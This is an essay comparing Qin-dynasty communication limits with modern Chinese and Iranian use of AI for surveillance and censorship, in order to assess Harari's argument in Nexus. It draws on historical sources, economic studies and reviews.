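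All this supports Harari's point about how slowly information reached Xianyang, but the long delays arose above the village level, between counties and between the county and the commandery. County officials could hear from a village and reply within days. The capital could avoid the longer delays only by giving local officials detailed rules and trusting them to follow these without asking, which is presumably one reason Qin law was so detailed and punished officials so readily.

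### Slow messages and the other causes of the collapse

Tong links slow communication directly to the fall of the empire. He argues that the connections between local governments were so weak that rebels could easily cut them, and that the central government learned of the revolts too late to respond. The publisher of Tong's book quotes Keith Knapp, a historian at The Citadel, who praises it for portraying a government "struggling to control all that it had conquered". Hong admires the detail but doubts that Qianling was typical of the other conquered territories, since nearby counties with better roads may have worked quite differently.

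That doubt matters for the collapse, because the revolt began far from Qianling, on the eastern plains. It also helps explain why Pines can call the Qin bureaucracy impressively effective while Tong describes one that barely functioned. Pines is writing about a state that had registered and conscripted its people for more than a century, whereas Qianling had been part of that state for little more than a decade.

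Lander puts more weight on the decision to keep expanding. In his view, Qin's greatest problem was keeping control of the many millions of people it had conquered in the lower Yellow River valley in the 220s. The First Emperor could have won some of them over with lower taxes and less labour service. Instead he attacked the nomads in the north, built the wall and invaded the far south. When the revolts began, large armies were on distant frontiers. The southern army never returned, and one of its commanders later made himself king there.

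Within months of the first uprising, rebels had restored the old kingdoms of Chu, Zhao, Qi, Yan and Wei, which shows how hostile Qin's new subjects were. Historians have also questioned the traditional account that forced labour drove peasants to revolt. One of them, Jack Dull, argued in 1983 that the leaders were not peasants.

In Sima Qian's account, the Second Emperor had his own brothers and several leading ministers killed. Sima Qian also writes that when a messenger from the east reported the rebellion, the emperor was furious and handed him over to be punished. The next messenger said that the rebels were only bandits and that local officials had nearly caught them all, which pleased the emperor. Sima Qian liked stories about rulers who refused to listen, so this one may be too neat. If it is true, the news arrived in time but the emperor would not believe it.

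The court eventually reacted. The general Zhang Han armed the convicts building the First Emperor's tomb, and within about six months of the first uprising he had defeated its leader, Chen Sheng. Everyone knew about the rebellion by the time Qin lost the war in 207, when the rebel general Xiang Yu beat Qin's main northern army and Zhang Han surrendered.

Slow messages probably helped the revolts spread, but they don't explain why Qin lost. In 154 BCE seven kings in the east rebelled against the Han emperor, whose messengers used the same kinds of horses and roads as Qin's. His generals defeated them in about three months. He had an army close at hand, and his brother, the king of Liang, stayed loyal and held a kingdom across the rebels' path.

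## Whether AI removes the limits that held the Qin back

China today is the best place to test the second half of Harari's claim, because its autocratic government rules 1.4 billion people and buys AI for its police and censors. Economists have measured how facial recognition affects protests there, but only up to 2020. Most of what outsiders know about language models in policing and censorship comes from tenders, job adverts, leaks and accounts that AI companies have banned. Like the Qin statutes, these sources are better evidence of what officials want than of what they achieve.

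### Informants, cameras and phones

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's system for collecting information depends more on people than on technology. Because the government keeps its surveillance figures secret, he used local reports, police gazettes, leaked documents and interviews with exiled dissidents, according to NetGalley's description of the book. He found that a fairly small secret police force directs millions of citizens who spy on people suspected of disloyalty. The American radio station WBUR (2024), which interviewed him, put the number of informants at 16 million and reported that spending on domestic security grew twenty-fourfold between 1991 and 2020.

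Sixteen million informants is about one person in ninety in China. Ceauşescu's Romania had roughly one informer for every 57 people, and Qin law made every household answer for its neighbours. China therefore has fewer informants per head than either, though a paid or recruited informant probably reports more than a farmer afraid of a fine. The Communist Party also has branches in workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods, which can recruit informants and check on them. In his interview with Parete, a researcher at the China Media Project, Pei also discussed how the party combines technology with grassroots mobilisation to catch dissent before it spreads.

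Phones and cameras have made collecting information much easier, but AI adds little to that step. It adds even less to transmitting information, which the telegraph had already made fast. Unlike in the telegraph's day, a government can now apply a rule directly to someone's phone. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) gives an example. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A user of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The joke appeared on his computer, vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague.

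An order from Xianyang had to pass through a commandery, a county and a district, and officials at each level could delay or ignore it. No local official had to act to stop the WeChat joke. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, presents this as AI censorship, but a list of banned phrases could have stopped the joke too. Another user who sent the same phrase got the same result, which is what such a list would produce.

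### Who reads it all?

Cameras are of little use if nobody can search the pictures. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) measured how much difference being able to search them makes. They matched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of facial-recognition firms. They also counted 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, using a database of news reports. They found that local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest.

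The effect of AI on unrest was hard to measure because the places with the most unrest also bought the most AI. The economists therefore used local weather, such as thunder and rain, which influenced whether a prefecture (the level of government between a province and a county) had unrest when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI contracts cut the effect by a quarter. The same increase in AI and cameras combined cut it by at least half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools made a clear difference.

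These results support Harari's view that processing was the bottleneck. They are weaker evidence about a serious uprising, because a protest that depends on the weather might easily not have happened. The police also chose where to buy AI, which could bias the results, although Beraja and colleagues found that past unrest and local leaders' career prospects did not explain the pattern. They do not consider AI the main reason for China's political stability, so Pei may well be right about the informants.

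Language models can monitor what people write and say, much as facial recognition monitors faces. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that AI now does much of China's online censorship and deletes banned material within seconds. Chinese law requires companies to censor their users, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell smaller firms the tools to do it. The state is also paying for models that can monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean in text, audio and video. Commercial models handle most of these languages too poorly to do this. If the new models work, the police will need far fewer officers who speak these languages.

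Courts and prisons also use AI. The Global Issues interview *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) describes the 206 System, which analyses evidence and recommends sentences, and prison software that tracks inmates' emotions from their faces, though such software may not read emotions reliably. Some descriptions of Chinese surveillance make it sound more unified than it is. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists China's social credit system as an AI system for mass surveillance that scores behaviour. Farrell, Newman and Wallace's *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) describes the social credit system as much messier and closer to the American system of credit reports.

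Censorship still depends partly on people. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job adverts for censors and found that companies still wanted human political and cultural judgement, though they expect better technology to reduce that need. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in another paper called *AI-tocracy*, tested a censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells and found that its decisions often differed from human censors' decisions. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale.

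Profiling a whole population produces many false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch most of the ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police would miss more threats if they made the system less sensitive and anger more people if they made it more sensitive. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better AI can't remove it.

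Better AI could greatly reduce the number of false alarms. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would produce about a hundred false alarms instead of 10,000. A second check would also help. If an AI read the full file of everyone the original system had flagged, again with 99 per cent accuracy, about a hundred innocent people would remain on the list with the ten real threats. The result would be worse in practice, because both checks would use some of the same faulty records. But AI can now read 10,000 files, a job that once took a building full of clerks.

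A ruler may not mind false alarms much. The Qin banished a whole group of five because one man had lied about his age.

### The dictator's dilemma

Faster reading does not help a ruler if the files are wrong. The more people fear a ruler, the less truthfully they report to him, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe named the "dictator's dilemma". Sima Qian's story about the Second Emperor and his messengers, if true, is a clear example.

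Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, explains the problem as a conflict between two things rulers want. They censor opponents to stop them from organising, but they also want to know what people think, so that a small protest does not suddenly become a revolution. People who are afraid to speak do not reveal what they think, so some autocracies run opinion polls that only officials may read, or invite petitions.

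Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI can make the problem worse. Farrell says he wrote the article partly out of annoyance with Harari, who had argued since 2018 that AI would favour dictators. The article describes a feedback loop that begins when a ruler's beliefs influence whom the police arrest. Engineers train a model on the arrest records, and it rates as dangerous the groups the police already distrusted. The police then watch those groups more closely and arrest more of them. The new arrests go into the next round of training, and the model's results present the ruler's own prejudice to him as a statistical finding.

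This can happen in a democracy too, but there the victims, journalists and opposition parties can point out the mistake. In an autocracy, people who notice it have good reason to keep quiet. Farrell and colleagues also give an example of officials corrupting the data directly. Xi long credited AI and big data with helping to end rural poverty. He later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into city flats to improve the figures, and that some of those villagers had become poor again.

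The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested a related problem with AI censorship. People who expect censorship avoid dangerous topics, so an AI trained on their posts has few examples of what it is supposed to catch. As Farrell describes the experiment, Yang used a real Chinese company's model to score the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site. Training the AI on more posts of the same kind hardly improved it, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. Yang's paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reports that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a government most needs its censors.

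Sources disagree somewhat about how much foreign data can help. Law says studies have found that it does not make up for what censorship removes, partly because people in China use puns and slang that rarely appear on Western sites. Both findings could be true if the foreign posts replace only part of what is lost.

Yang's experiment may exaggerate the problem for a censor in 2026. Large language models learn from text from all over the world, so they already have much of the uncensored material that he had to add. They are also better at understanding puns and hints. But they can't read an opinion that nobody expresses. In November 2022, people across China protested against Covid lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper. Everyone understood the message, but the sheets contained no banned words.

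Chinese regulation adds another distortion. Ryan and colleagues describe a national standard under which AI companies must reject any source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it is "illegal or undesirable information". Such rules in China cover criticism that the government considers subversive or harmful to the national image. An official who asks a model trained under these rules why people are angry may get the same answer a frightened subordinate would give. The standard applies to services offered to the public, so the security services could keep an unfiltered model for themselves, but the ruler would then depend on them for bad news, as dictators usually have.

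Fear still helps a ruler in some ways. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) mathematically models people who weigh their wish to speak out against the punishment they expect. When they stay silent, the government gains control without having to punish them. It knows less about them, but they cause it less trouble, at least for a while.

### Can sensors bypass frightened officials?

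The natural reply to Farrell and colleagues is that a modern ruler no longer has to ask his officials what is happening. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) makes a version of this argument about the internet, saying that the Chinese government allows enough online speech to keep itself informed but blocks people when they try to organise. Phones and cameras could provide still more information, without relying on people who might be afraid to report the truth.

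China's experience with Covid suggests that removing these limits is harder than it sounds. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a fast online system for reporting infectious diseases, but it depended on local people to enter the cases. When Covid appeared in Wuhan, local authorities did not use it. They punished a doctor who had raised the alarm, and kept announcing that there were no new cases until important local political meetings were over.

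The government's Covid health codes relied less on local reports. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they could travel or even leave home. In 2022, people in Henan province could not withdraw money from several rural banks after a corruption scandal. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that local officials reportedly turned the savers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anyone in Beijing who looked only at the health data would have mistaken the savers for possible Covid cases. The savers exposed the trick by complaining in public, which is the kind of feedback that censorship removes.

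So automatic data can bypass local officials only if those officials can't change it. A camera that sends its pictures straight to the capital might meet that condition. The health codes did not, because local governments needed access to them for their work.

Harari is right that an algorithm has no career to protect, but officials who do have one can also use AI to write better reports about themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the chatbot to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to silence critics in China and abroad.

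### Who makes the arrests?

The status reports that OpenAI saw also suggest that this work still needs many people. They described an operation with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on local computers. An official reporting on his own unit has a motive to exaggerate, but OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the tactics. Other users that the company banned had asked for help designing or advertising social media monitoring tools, but usually not running them.

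AI can reduce the number of police on the street. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is the best evidence that better processing eases enforcement as well. But AI doesn't make control cheap. Law quotes a Taiwanese estimate that China spent about 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. He says it is unclear whether AI has lowered the bill since. China can afford this spending because it has an industrial economy, which the Qin lacked.

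Iran's government can use software to identify protesters and threaten them, but it still needed armed men willing to shoot when surveillance did not frighten people enough. The headscarf cameras that Harari cites text women a warning within seconds, before any human has checked it, as Robyn Arianrhod notes in Australian Book Review. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women kept defying the dress code, and that the cameras did not prevent a huge uprising across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

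### What the reviewers of Nexus objected to

Some of the best-known criticism of *Nexus* has little to do with the Qin. In *The Doom Nexus*, Ferguson (2025) writes that Harari's alarm about AI rests on "shallow scholarship" and that readers buy his books for the doom rather than the history. He describes *Homo Deus*, Harari's second bestseller, as essentially a repeat of the first with less history and more prophecy. Even if this complaint about Harari's work as a whole is fair, Harari could still be right about ancient empires.

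Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* is more specific, accusing Harari of passing over inconvenient details. For example, it says his account of the fall of the Roman Republic concentrates on poor information networks and leaves out failed land reform and political brinkmanship. It adds that he overlooks how well those networks served Julius Caesar, whose reports from Gaul quickly reached Rome and helped him become dictator.

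The complaint about missing causes applies less to the Qin pages, where Harari mentions taxes, conscription and resentment. Caesar's reports are more relevant because, like the First Emperor's inscriptions, they spread one man's message over a long distance.

The *Reason* reviewer also says that Harari assumes bad news about AI will continue, as if nobody would ever find countermeasures. This objection applies to the second half of his argument. The Chinese protesters who held up blank sheets of paper and the Iranian women who ignored the cameras support the objection. But governments learn too, and the Chinese authorities later detained some of the protesters.

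Arianrhod, who writes about mathematics and science, finds Harari's historical perspective fresh but says he sometimes cherry-picks. She mentions the Qin only to note that he treats standard weights and measures as a story about bureaucracy rather than mathematics. Neither she nor the *Reason* reviewer checks his Qin pages against the excavated laws. The charge of cherry-picking is partly fair for those pages, most clearly on the penalty for failing to report a criminal.
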